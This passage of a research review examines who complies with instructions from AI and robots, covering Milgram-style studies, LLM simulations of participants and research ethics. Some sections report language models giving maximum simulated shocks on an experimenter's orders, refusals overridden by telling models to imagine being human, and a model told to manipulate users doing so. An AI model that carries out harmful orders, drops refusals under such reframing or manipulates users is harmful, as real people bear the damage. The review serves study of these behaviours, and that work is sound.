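Following up on a conversation only partly shows what the person did next. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. For some of these people, journalists had corroborated the events described in the chats, which helps establish what they did afterward. But the researchers recruited participants because of the harm, so the sample leaves out anyone who received similar replies and dismissed them.

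Records from workplaces could be more informative, because software that assigns shifts or deliveries can log each instruction and whether the worker carried it out. The shop and café that Andon Labs put under AI managers are early examples, but two small businesses are too few to estimate a rate, and researchers were ready to step in. Employees may also follow an AI's schedule only because they want to be paid. To separate the AI's influence from the employer's, a company would have to issue some of the same instructions through a human manager.

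A sudden change in a chatbot can serve as a rough natural experiment. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. Among the accounts that gave a date, Morrin and colleagues found that harm had mostly begun between April and September of that year. Other changes could also explain this timing, since ChatGPT gained memory across conversations that April and more people were using chatbots. The support group also began collecting the accounts in August 2025, when problems from the previous few months would have been fresh in people's minds. People were already taking the chatbot's advice before the update, so the comparison would be between two versions of the chatbot rather than between having its advice and not having it.

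## Which people comply more

People usually differ in how they respond to the same instruction. The men in Milgram's first experiment all heard the same script, and about a third refused to go to the end. Researchers have tried to predict such differences from personality, ability, knowledge of AI, age and nationality. Most of the evidence on machines concerns advice, because few experiments with machine instructions have had enough participants to compare different kinds of people.

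### Personality

Milgram was sure that obedience had some basis in personality, but he admitted that he had not found it. In *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015) looked for it among people who had played a fake television game show in France. The host had told players to punish another player's wrong answers with electric shocks of up to 460 volts. The other player was an actor, and the shocks were fake. Eight months later, the researchers telephoned 66 of the players under the pretence of an opinion poll and measured their personalities with a list of 40 adjectives.

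Players who were more conscientious (organised and dutiful) or more agreeable (warm and cooperative) had given stronger shocks, with correlations of .34 and .26 respectively, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Extraversion, neuroticism and openness to experience had no detectable relationship with shock strength. Players who placed themselves further left politically had given weaker shocks, with a correlation of .32.

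A strength of the study is that it measured real behaviour. But the players described themselves after the experiment, and someone who had shocked a stranger on a host's orders might later have preferred to think of themselves as dutiful. Bègue and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter much, because personality is fairly stable and eight months had passed. The sample size is a bigger worry, because a study of 66 people can reliably detect only correlations of about .34 or more. Weaker correlations reach statistical significance mainly when chance has inflated them, so the published figures are probably too high.

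Researchers have studied authoritarian attitudes for longer as a predictor of obedience. As Bègue and colleagues recount, Alan Elms and Milgram followed up some participants from the first four shock experiments and found that the obedient ones scored higher on the F-scale, a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes. Some later studies found the same link and others did not. In his shortened version of the experiment, Burger found links between obedience and two other traits, empathic concern and the desire for control. But many studies have found no trait that predicts obedience, and some of the studies that did find one fell short of basic methodological standards.

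For machines, the closest evidence is about whether people accept robots, meaning that they like them, trust them or intend to use them. *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) pooled 26 studies with 1,611 participants. Acceptance was higher among people who were more agreeable (a correlation of .20), extraverted (.25) or open to experience (.24). The studies showed signs of publication bias, so the true correlations may be lower.

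Agreeableness therefore predicts both obedience to a human and acceptance of a robot, but that doesn't mean it predicts obedience to a robot, since someone can enjoy a robot's company and still refuse its orders. Of the studies that Esterwood and colleagues could sort by task, only one had a robot trying to change what people thought or did. If agreeable people obey because they dislike upsetting others, the trait should matter less when the order comes from a machine with no feelings.

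The estimated overall relationship between conscientiousness and acceptance of robots was near zero (−.02), but it came from only 123 people, and its interval runs from −.50 to .45. Conscientious people could be much more accepting of robots or much less, so this estimate does not necessarily conflict with the French result.

### Ability and thinking style

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant that sometimes gave wrong answers. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, people working alone got about 46% right. Accuracy rose to 71% when the assistant was correct and fell to about 31% when it was wrong.

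Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answers with little scrutiny. They found it was more common among people who trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or had a lower "need for cognition" (enjoyment of hard thinking). Time pressure and payment for correct answers changed overall accuracy, but a faulty AI still made people less accurate.

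The result for intelligence can be explained largely without deference, because people who can solve the puzzle can see that the AI is wrong, while those who can't lack that evidence. In signal detection terms, intelligence may improve the ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) without changing the general readiness to accept advice (c). To separate the two, researchers would need to measure how often people of different ability accept both correct and wrong advice.

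Trust is more likely to affect a person's general readiness to go along with AI, since someone who trusts AI will tend to accept its correct answers too. Trust also seems to matter only for some requests. In the coins task, attitudes towards AI did not predict who followed ChatGPT's rule, perhaps because an arbitrary rule doesn't depend on the AI being right about anything.

### Knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that complete beginners would be wary of AI, people with a little knowledge would be overconfident in it, and people with a lot would be more discerning. They tested this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries.

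Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. A supposed teammate, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then made a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers scored each person's background in AI by combining familiarity (such as having read about AI), experience (such as programming) and two quiz questions. These are the estimated shares of answers that people changed after AI advice:

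| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape, but the differences are modest, and changing an answer is not the same as over-reliance, since a change counts equally whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants also had good reason to want help. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Under the evidence standard, it is hard to blame someone who can barely do the task for accepting advice from an AI that had supposedly "undergone extensive testing".

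The quiz also could not measure as much as the label "knowledge" suggests. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions correctly, so few people can have scored near the top.

Horowitz and Kahn also looked at how often people improved their answer when they changed it. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with little AI background were improvements, as expected by chance, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background. Knowing about AI wouldn't obviously help anyone recognise an aircraft, so background may partly reflect attention or general ability.

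*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, while the comparison group did so 9.0% of the time. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

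Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The comparison group responded almost the same way in both cases.

However, the groups differed in much more than training. The cadets were all American and took part in 2025, while the others came from nine countries and took part in 2022. The cadets were also better at the task. They answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the others. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice questions measure skill only roughly. In the combined sample, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice, which is evidence against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

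The study also doesn't show whether cadets were too sceptical. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. But the number of rounds they analysed equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% apparently includes people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

### Age and other personal characteristics

Children may be more open to influence from robots than adults. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted a classic conformity test in which people answer an easy visual question after hearing others give the same wrong answer. According to Gizmodo's *Robot Peer Pressure Is the Newest Tech Threat*, 60 adults took the test alone, with three human peers or with three small humanoid robots. The peers were unanimously wrong in two of every three tests. Adults often went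 along with the humans but not with the robots.

When Vollmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with children aged seven to nine, the children did conform to the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. That figure excludes the questions they answered correctly, so it is not the overall rate at which they conformed.

The children's experiment had no group with human peers, so it cannot show whether children treat robots like people or give in to any group more easily. The adult result is also less firm than the title implies, because with about 20 adults per group, the researchers could have missed a modest influence from the robots. The robots only stated their own answers, so the experiment measured conformity, and a child who copies a robot's answer might still refuse its order to misbehave.

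The available evidence does not show that older adults are especially likely to obey computers. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were aged 18 to 93, and age made almost no difference to how often they changed their answers after AI advice. A 50-year age gap corresponded to an estimated difference of at most about 2.5 percentage points. Bègue and colleagues also found no reliable link between age and shock level, but their oldest participant was 54. Neither study shows how someone with dementia, for example, would respond to a persistent chatbot.

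In Luettgau and colleagues' British advice trial, younger people and people with more chatbot experience were slightly more likely to say they had followed GPT-4o's advice. The difference was larger for religious believers. If the estimate is on the usual log-odds scale, believers had about 1.6 times the odds of saying they had followed the advice, equivalent to 81% against 72%. Education and gender made no detectable difference.

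These are self-reports, so the differences may reflect who takes advice, who brings problems that are easy to act on, or who likes to say yes to researchers. For experienced users, the causation could also be reversed, since people who find a chatbot's suggestions useful are more likely to keep using it.

In the aircraft experiment, women changed their answers more often than men did, by 3.5 percentage points after advice from an AI and 3.4 points after advice from a human analyst. Because the two gaps are nearly the same, the result is not evidence that women comply more with AI in particular.

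### Countries and cultures

Blass found only a small gap between American and foreign obedience rates. Google DeepMind's manipulation trial found differences between India, Britain and the United States, but that comparison included people who had never spoken to the AI. In the aircraft experiment, people in China, the United States and seven other countries did the same task, but Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for country to study other predictors. Their data would not support a clean comparison between China and the United States, because the American sample represented all adults and the Chinese sample only those in cities, and different survey companies recruited the two samples.

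Recruitment can affect comparisons between countries because panel members are not typical citizens. One country's panel may consist largely of people who answer surveys every week and worry about having their work rejected, while another's may consist of well-educated people who are curious about technology. The first group might follow instructions more closely for reasons unrelated to national culture.

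Translation can change the instruction. English "please continue" works for almost any speaker, but a translator into Japanese or Korean must choose a level of politeness. A blunt form may turn a request into an order, while a very polite one may make the robot sound like a shop assistant. Rating scales are also hard to translate. People in some countries may avoid the ends of a scale more than people in others, which would affect self-reported compliance even if behaviour were the same.

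Payment can also distort comparisons between countries. If researchers ran the coins task in a poorer country with the same $1.20 at stake, disobeying the rule would be worth more to participants there. Fewer might follow it, and a careless reader would conclude that their culture was less obedient. Setting the payment at the same share of a local hourly wage, rather than converting it at the exchange rate, would help.

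Each country also needs its own baseline arm. Suppose 70% of people in country A and 60% in country B do what an AI tells them, but 50% in A and 30% in B would have done it anyway. Raw compliance is higher in A, but the instruction effect is larger in B, at 30 points compared with 20 in A.

Even statistics pooled from many studies can create the appearance of a cultural difference. Esterwood and colleagues report that personality significantly predicted acceptance of robots in Europe but not in Asia, although the correlations were nearly identical (.32 and .31). The Asian estimate was less certain because it came from only three studies, compared with ten for Europe.

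### Questionnaires and past behaviour

If a trait makes some people comply with machines, a questionnaire might identify them in advance. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) tested a popular questionnaire, the Disposition to Trust Inventory. Respondents say whether they agree with 12 statements, such as "Most people are honest in their dealings with others."

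Gurney and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in which people searched buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. People lost a little time by wearing the gear, but much more if they met a threat without it. The researchers compared two predictors of how often a person followed the robot's later recommendations: the questionnaire score and whether the person had followed the first recommendation.

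| Participants | Buildings | Followed the first recommendation | One point higher on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 online | 24 | +8.6 points | +0.7 (not significant) |
| 49 West Point cadets | 120 | +4.3 points | +0.4 (not significant) |
| 148 online | 45 | +11.5 points | −5.2 points |

The last two columns give the change in later compliance, in percentage points. A single choice predicted later compliance in all three experiments. The questionnaire predicted it in only one, where the more trusting people complied *less*. The questionnaire also didn't predict the first choice, when a general disposition should matter most because people don't yet know anything about the robot.

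Early behaviour has an advantage as a predictor because it is the same act that researchers want to predict. Whether someone puts on the gear depends on how much they trust the robot, how much they mind the delay, how well they understand the game and whether they are paying attention. The first choice reflects all of these, while the questionnaire measures only trust, and in people rather than robots. Gurney and colleagues add that people tend to stay consistent with what they have already done.

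In the experiment with 45 buildings, the robot made its first mistake at the sixth. Whether people followed its next recommendation predicted their later compliance even better, with a difference of almost 19 points between those who did and those who didn't. They had already seen the robot fail, so this choice also showed how they reacted to a mistake. Even so, a model with this choice and the type of explanation the robot gave accounted for only 22% of the variation between people.

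Past behaviour has its own limits as a measure of undue compliance. The robots were usually right, so a person who kept following them was mostly making good decisions. The method also requires at least one earlier instruction, so it can't help if the first instruction is the dangerous one. It may not work when the request changes, since someone who puts on protective gear when a robot tells them to may not hand over a driving licence.

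One questionnaire's poor results do not show that all questionnaires predict compliance poorly. The inventory's creators designed it for online shopping and checked it against what people said they would do, not what they did. Their article has more than 6,000 citations, including many in research on AI and robots, but Gurney and colleagues found no publication that had validated the inventory for that use. Scales that measure negative attitudes to robots or the propensity to trust automation are closer to the subject, but their creators did not design them to predict compliance either.

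Questions about people's attitudes to AI predict compliance in some analyses but not others. Trust in AI predicted cognitive surrender in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Horowitz and Kahn used seven statements, including "I find artificial intelligence sinister", and report that people with more positive views were more likely to follow AI advice. Among the cadets and their comparison group, Kahn and colleagues found that the same statements did not predict who followed *wrong* advice. A useful questionnaire of susceptibility would have to predict compliance with bad instructions better than compliance with good ones, because otherwise it would identify people who are merely cooperative.

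### Is there a trait of susceptibility to AI?

None of these studies establishes that some people have a stable trait that makes them comply with AI. Researchers would need to find the same people complying unduly with different machines, on different tasks and on different days. Gurney and colleagues' reanalysis comes closest to such a test, because its cadets completed eight missions, each with a different robot. How often cadets followed the first robot did not predict how often they followed the other seven. This is only weak evidence against a trait, because there were 49 cadets and they complied at similar rates.

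A trait of susceptibility to AI would also have to be more than a general tendency to do as one is told. Women and people who were bad at recognising aircraft changed their answers more often after AI advice, but almost equally so after human advice. An agreeable person may obey a robot for the same reason that they obey a professor. To show that a trait is specific to AI, researchers must find that it affects compliance with an AI more than compliance with a person. Statisticians call this an interaction, and for a trait that divides people into "high" and "low" it is a difference between two source effects:

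$$\text{interaction} = (p_{\text{AI, high}} - p_{\text{human, high}}) - (p_{\text{AI, low}} - p_{\text{human, low}})$$

where each p is the share who comply in one of four groups. Each share has its own sampling error, and all four errors add up. If there are n people per group and a share p of them comply, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The Polish study that compared a robot with a professor had 40 participants. Dividing that many people into more and less agreeable halves would leave 10 in each of the four groups. If about 70% complied, the margin of error for the interaction between agreeableness and who gives the instructions would be 57 percentage points either way, so the experiment could miss almost any realistic interaction.

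Researchers need about 660 people in total to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference between compliance with AI and human instructions. They need about 2,600 to detect a 10-point interaction, where that difference is 10 points larger among people in one half of a trait's scores than in the other, and more than 10,000 to detect a 5-point interaction. Using people's full trait scores instead of splitting them into halves reduces these numbers somewhat, but a study of 40 people would still be too small.

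When a small study finds that a trait predicts compliance in one group but not in another, the finding is usually weak evidence that the groups differ. Bègue and colleagues found that women who had taken part in strikes and protests, or would consider it, gave weaker shocks (a correlation of .38 in size), but they found no relationship among men (.01). With 31 women and 35 men, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between the correlations about one time in eight. Researchers who test several traits in several groups can expect to find a few such patterns even if none is real.

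The aircraft experiment is large enough to do better, since its 9,000 participants received advice from both humans and AI. But Horowitz and Kahn fitted their curve for AI background only to the rounds with AI advice. If the same rise and fall appears in the rounds with a human analyst, the pattern reflects how people with different backgrounds take advice in general.

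## Virtual victims and simulated participants

Studies large enough to compare different kinds of people are expensive, and ethical objections rule out Milgram's full procedure. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the victim with a virtual character or the participant with a language model.

### A victim everyone knows is fictional

*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) put 34 people in a room with projection screens for walls. Wearing 3D glasses, 23 of them saw and heard a life-sized virtual woman behind a window. They tested her memory for pairs of words, and after each of her 20 wrong answers they had to turn up a dial and press a button to give her a "shock". She grew more upset, said she had never agreed to this, and slumped forward near the end. The other 11 participants saw her only for a few seconds at the start,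 then read her answers as text, without any protests. A real experimenter sat beside each participant. All the participants knew that the woman and the shocks were not real.

All 11 people in the text group gave every shock. Six of the 23 who could see the woman stopped early, three of them just before the last shock, when she seemed to be unconscious. Slater and colleagues left out one person who had stopped after five shocks. Including that person would raise the share who stopped from 26% to 29%. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop at some point, compared with one of the 11.

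Participants who could see the woman also showed physical signs of stress. Their average heart rate rose from 74 to 78 beats per minute during the test, while the text group's showed no significant change. Their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, was also higher, mainly during the later shocks. When the woman did not answer the 28th question, they waited a median of 23 seconds before calling her silence incorrect, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them repeated the question. Two admitted they had emphasized the correct answers to help her.

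The woman protested when participants saw her on the screen but not when they communicated with her only through text, so the experiment cannot show whether people reacted to her appearance or to her objections.

Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, measured more carefully how much participants helped the learner. Forty male students tested a virtual man, and six quit. The researchers recorded how much louder each student read the correct word than the other words. Twenty controls read the same words with no virtual man present, and they read the correct word about 4 decibels louder, presumably because it was in capital letters. For the students facing the virtual man, the difference was another 2 to 3 decibels larger on average.

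Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues conclude that this refutes Milgram's "agentic state", because people who obeyed were still paying attention to the victim. The finding counts against one half of Milgram's theory, that obedient people stop noticing the harm. The other half is that they hold the experimenter responsible for the shocks, and someone can believe that while trying to help the victim. The comparison was also not randomised, and the controls were older and took part later.

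In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) had 14 professional actors stand in for ordinary participants. The actors developed characters with a director and then took part in Milgram's experiment across five versions. Each version had about three actors, and it is hard to know whether the actor or the character was obeying.

### Would the same people obey if the shocks were real?

Participants' distress in virtual reality doesn't show whether they would obey if they believed the victim was real. Someone may be terrified of a glass floor at the top of a tower and still walk across it because they know it will hold, but they might refuse if they expected it to break. Some of Slater's participants said they could continue only by reminding themselves that nothing was really happening, so knowing that the scene was fictional seems to have helped them obey.

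The obedience rates also suggest this. In the two virtual experiments, 74% and 85% of people facing the victim gave every shock, compared with 40% in Milgram's version with the learner in the same room. Yet the experimenters in the virtual studies put less pressure on participants. Slater's told people who hesitated that continuing was "best for the experiment", but reminded them twice in the same sentence that they could stop. The 2018 experimenter used only Milgram's first prod, "Please continue." Weaker prods should have lowered obedience, so something else must have raised it. The obvious candidate is participants' knowledge that the victim was not real, although Slater's virtual woman also protested less violently than Milgram's actor, which may also have contributed.

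Virtual reality is therefore more useful for comparing situations than for estimating how many people would obey. If people hesitate longer when they can see a virtual victim, they may well hesitate longer when they can see a victim outside the laboratory too. Even such comparisons are uncertain, because a change that affects people who know the victim is fictional may not affect people who think they are hurting someone.

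Making the experimenter virtual as well, as Slater and colleagues planned to do, would help research on obeying machines. Unlike a virtual victim, which only represents a real one, a virtual supervisor really is a machine giving instructions. Researchers could then drop the victim and have the supervisor ask participants to spend real money or effort, so that nothing important in the experiment is fictional.

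### A language model in the participant's chair

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) simulated Milgram's participants with a GPT-3 model that is now very old. A program wrote most of the story, including the voltage and the learner's reactions. At each step it added a name, such as "Mr. Lopez", and the model wrote what that person did next. The model then classified its own sentence as a shock or a refusal, and the program added one of Milgram's prods if necessary. The 100 simulated participants differed only in their titles and surnames.

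Seventy-five of these 100 continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 men. In both the simulation and the original experiment, most refusals came after the learner started pounding on the wall at 300 volts.

The model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's experiment, so the model could have been repeating them. Aher and colleagues therefore invented a new scenario, a supposed study of which voices keep a driver awake. Whenever the driver drove dangerously, the participant had to "submerge" the driver in water. After the 20th submersion the driver stopped driving and honked the horn, and after the 22nd the driver went silent. Again, 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end.

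This makes it unlikely that the model was only repeating Milgram's text. But the new story kept the same structure, with small steps, an insistent experimenter and a protest at step 20. A model that had learned how such stories usually go could reproduce the pattern even if it had learned nothing else about how people behave.

Matching one figure is also weak evidence, because obedience varied widely across versions of Milgram's experiment. A convincing simulation would have to reproduce that variation, for example by showing obedience fall sharply when participants choose the shock level themselves.

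### Testing the models themselves

Later researchers used Milgram's procedure to study how models behave, which matters because companies now let models carry out long series of actions. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, May 2026) tested 11 open-weight models in the teacher's role. A program played the experimenter and the learner. The model had to begin each reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE", and could then add a comment. There were 12 shock buttons, and the experimenter had five prods. Each model went through the experiment 30 times in each of eight conditions, for 2,640 runs in total.

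Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that most models "reached or approached the final shock level". This describes the highest button each model pressed in any of its 30 runs. By that measure, Milgram's participants who chose their own shock levels also reached the maximum, because one of the 40 did. Across all runs, however, the models gave the final shock in 800 of 2,640 (30%), and in the condition closest to Milgram's, in 65 of 330 (20%).

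The models also differed enormously. The table shows how many runs ended with the final shock in that condition, and in an otherwise identical one where the program deleted the model's earlier comments from the conversation:

| Model | Comments kept | Comments deleted |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
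| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Six other models combined | 1 of 180 | 1 of 180 |

Software that runs AI agents often deletes such comments to save space, which removes any doubts the model expressed and leaves only a list of the buttons it pressed. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue whatever pattern they see in the conversation, and they recommend keeping the comments. DeepSeek-V3's results strongly support this recommendation, even if the suspected explanation is wrong.

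Some refusals may also have gone uncounted. If a reply didn't begin with one of the two permitted words, the program discarded it and asked again, and the next reply might be "PRESSED". For the two gpt-oss models, between 32% and 62% of replies broke the format, depending on the condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these were refusals, but they have not checked.

CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* describes a similar test by Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa and colleagues. They ran the experiment 80 times with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi, and 79% of the agents continued to 450 volts. If a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine it was human, which probably overrode some refusals and raised the figure.

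### Why a model's obedience does not stand for people's

These percentages can't be compared directly with Milgram's 65% because they don't describe a population. Thirty runs of one model are repeated samples from a single system, and the 11 models were not chosen to represent humanity. Leaving out LFM2-24B alone would cut the rate in the condition closest to Milgram's from 20% to 12%. Some causes of the models' obedience also have no human counterpart. A model could forget its own objections between shocks, and a refusal could be ignored because it began with the wrong word.

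Researchers who use a model to stand in for people usually give it a persona, with traits such as age, job or personality. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024), for example, gives models different personalities in a Milgram set-up and records when they withdraw. It drops runs in which the model strays from the story, which could bias the results if models stray more often when they refuse.

Personas can also change results in unintended ways. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports 41,904 trials of classic psychology experiments on AI agents. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, which suggests that the model was recalling the textbook result. A one-sentence persona could erase, weaken or reverse an effect. A difference between simulated nurses and soldiers, for example, might therefore reflect how their personas were worded.

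More capable models do not necessarily simulate human participants more accurately. Aher and colleagues asked simulated people general-knowledge questions, including the melting point of aluminium. Real people's median answer was 240°C, and their answers varied widely. With newer models, most simulated people gave the correct figure, 660°C. Such accuracy would undermine a simulated study of over-reliance, because people who already know the answer have little reason to accept wrong advice from an AI.

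Simulated results should therefore be checked against results from people who did the same task. The check should cover averages, differences between conditions, and differences between individuals. It is most convincing when the human results are too recent to be in the model's training data.

### Simulated users and manipulative replies

Google DeepMind's manipulation trial allows a direct comparison. Besides the conversations with real participants, Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial ones on public policy, in which a language model played the user. A language model then counted the replies that contained manipulative tactics:

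| Instructions to the persuading model | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue the goal, no tactics specified | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The persuading model used manipulative tactics more than twice as often with simulated users as with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the two groups behaved differently. All the simulated users had instructions to take an interest in the arguments and ask follow-up or challenging questions, while a real participant can type "ok" and wait for the conversation to end. More argumentative users may have given the model more chances to use pressure, although the study did not test this.

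An appendix to the study calls the two sets of results "broadly similar", which is fair for the ranking but not for the rates. Telling the model to manipulate roughly tripled the rate of manipulation in both sets, but the rates were higher in the artificial conversations, so a company that relied on them would have overestimated how often its model manipulates real people.

These conversations also could not have shown how many people would follow the AI's advice. The researchers told some simulated users to accept it and others to resist it, so any compliance rate would largely have reflected those instructions.

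### What simulation can and cannot do

Simulation is useful for piloting experiments. In their first attempt, Aher and colleagues found that the model kept writing that participants had ended the experiment, but their program had no way to record this. They fixed the problem before collecting their results. With real participants, the same gap would have wasted people's time, and in a distressing experiment it could have kept someone there after they had tried to leave.

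Simulation can also help find dangerous wording in a chatbot's instructions. A developer could run a thousand versions of the instructions with simulated users, pick out those that produce the most threats or false promises, and have people read the replies. This requires only a rough ranking, which the DeepMind comparison suggests simulation can provide, at least when the differences are large. It may still miss harmful versions that cause trouble only with real users.

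Screening models is the most straightforward use of these experiments, because the behaviour being measured is the model's own. Someone choosing a model to run a hospital's ordering system has good reason to care that one gave the final shock in 28 of 30 runs and another in none. They should still test both on hospital tasks, since a model that refuses to shock an imaginary learner may still carry out a dangerous drug order.

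Simulation cannot estimate how many people in a population would comply. The error in such an estimate has two parts:

$$\text{error} = (\text{model's true rate} - \text{people's true rate}) + \text{sampling error}$$

Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error. With 10,000 simulated participants and a rate of 75%, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. The model's true rate could still differ from the human rate by 30 points, which only data from people can reveal.

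## What research ethics permits

Measuring how often people comply requires human participants, so researchers have to give them instructions they ought to refuse. Following a harmless instruction may not be undue, but giving a harmful one risks causing the damage the researchers want to prevent. Researchers can fake a victim, as Milgram did, but participants who believe the victim is real suffer distress. They can limit financial losses to a dollar or two, but people may be more careful when their savings are at stake. Testing whether people reject bad advice also requires giving them bad advice, which they may act on before learning that it was bad.

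### Baumrind against Milgram

The psychologist Diana Baumrind attacked Milgram's first study in *Some thoughts on ethics of research* (1964), a year after he published it. She argued that participants have a right to expect a psychologist to care about their welfare. She thought a study's aims rarely conflict with such care, provided the researcher considers the participants' interests when planning it.

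Baumrind thought it significant that Milgram described his volunteers' sweating, trembling and stuttering in a detached tone. According to the Open University's *The case against Milgram*, she thought this distress was reason enough to halt the experiment. She accepted that medical researchers sometimes have no way to test a treatment without harming people, but she thought social psychology was unlikely to save lives. She also saw few parallels between Milgram's laboratory and the Nazi death camps, which weakened his claim that the knowledge was worth the distress.

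Her best argument is that people who volunteer at a university expect the psychologist to look after them, and Milgram's procedure exploited that trust. This is also an objection to the method, because someone who keeps pressing switches on the assumption that Yale would not let anyone get hurt may behave differently under an authority they have no reason to trust.

Milgram replied later in 1964 that he had not set out to cause stress, and that his results had disturbed people more than his methods had. Macmillan's *The Aftereffects of Milgram's Study* quotes him asking who would have objected "if everyone had broken off at 'slight shock'". The question is fair, but his other defence, that the stress was unexpected, applies only to the earliest sessions. Elms (2009), in *Obedience Lite*, recalls watching about 100 participants from behind a two-way mirror in the summer of 1961, when he was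 Milgram's research assistant. The participants' emotion astonished them both at first, but Milgram knew about it by the time he ran most versions of the experiment.

The participants' opinions gave Milgram a stronger defence. In a follow-up questionnaire, 84% said they were glad to have taken part, and only about 1% said they were sorry. A psychiatrist who interviewed 40 of them a year later found no lasting harm. Their approval seems to weaken the claim that the experiment wronged them, but they could not consent retrospectively, and someone who has obeyed orders to shock a screaming stranger has a motive to believe that it served a purpose.

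Milgram's debriefing was also incomplete. Elms reports that at the end of the hour, most participants learned only that the shock generator's labels applied to small animals and that the learner's shocks had been much milder than they seemed. They went home believing they had given someone real shocks. Milgram kept up this deception because he had many more sessions to run, and he sent everyone a full report later. Elms argues that this was defensible because participants no longer believed they had done severe harm.

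### Consent, deception and debriefing

In 1979 a US national commission published the Belmont Report, which still underlies American rules for research on people. Congress had set up the commission after learning that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, and protecting those less able to decide. Beneficence means keeping risks low and weighing them against the benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers don't pick people merely because they are easy to recruit or control.

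Researchers may deceive participants under some conditions. Under the Belmont Report, they may withhold information if the study cannot work otherwise, they hide no more than minimal risks, and they plan to debrief participants afterwards. The American Psychological Association's ethics code sets similar conditions for deception and also bars psychologists from deceiving people about anything they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They should explain the deception preferably as soon as each person finishes, and no later than the end of data collection, and then let participants withdraw their data.

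The code's limit on distress might have allowed Milgram's first sessions, because he did not foresee the distress, but it would have ruled out the later versions, when he knew to expect it. He came close to meeting the code's deadline for explaining the study to participants, although his delay looks bad today.

As machines improve, it gets harder for researchers to meet the requirement that deception be necessary. Cormier and colleagues had little choice but to use a hidden operator in 2013. A researcher who wants a machine that argues can now use a chatbot, and would need some other reason to fake one.

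### Pressing people to stay when they may leave

Obedience experiments conflict most directly with the right to withdraw. Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, considers this the central ethical issue, ahead of the stress and the deception. Under the American Psychological Association's 2002 rules, researchers must tell participants beforehand that they can leave and must respect their wish to leave. Milgram's experimenter challenged that wish every time he used a prod, a scripted instruction to continue.

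The Open University's account offers a partial defence of Milgram. Fourteen of his first 40 participants left, so they had a choice, and he was studying whether people would use their right to withdraw. But participants may not have known they had that right. Telling them "You have no other choice, you must go on" misrepresented it, whereas "Please continue" did not.

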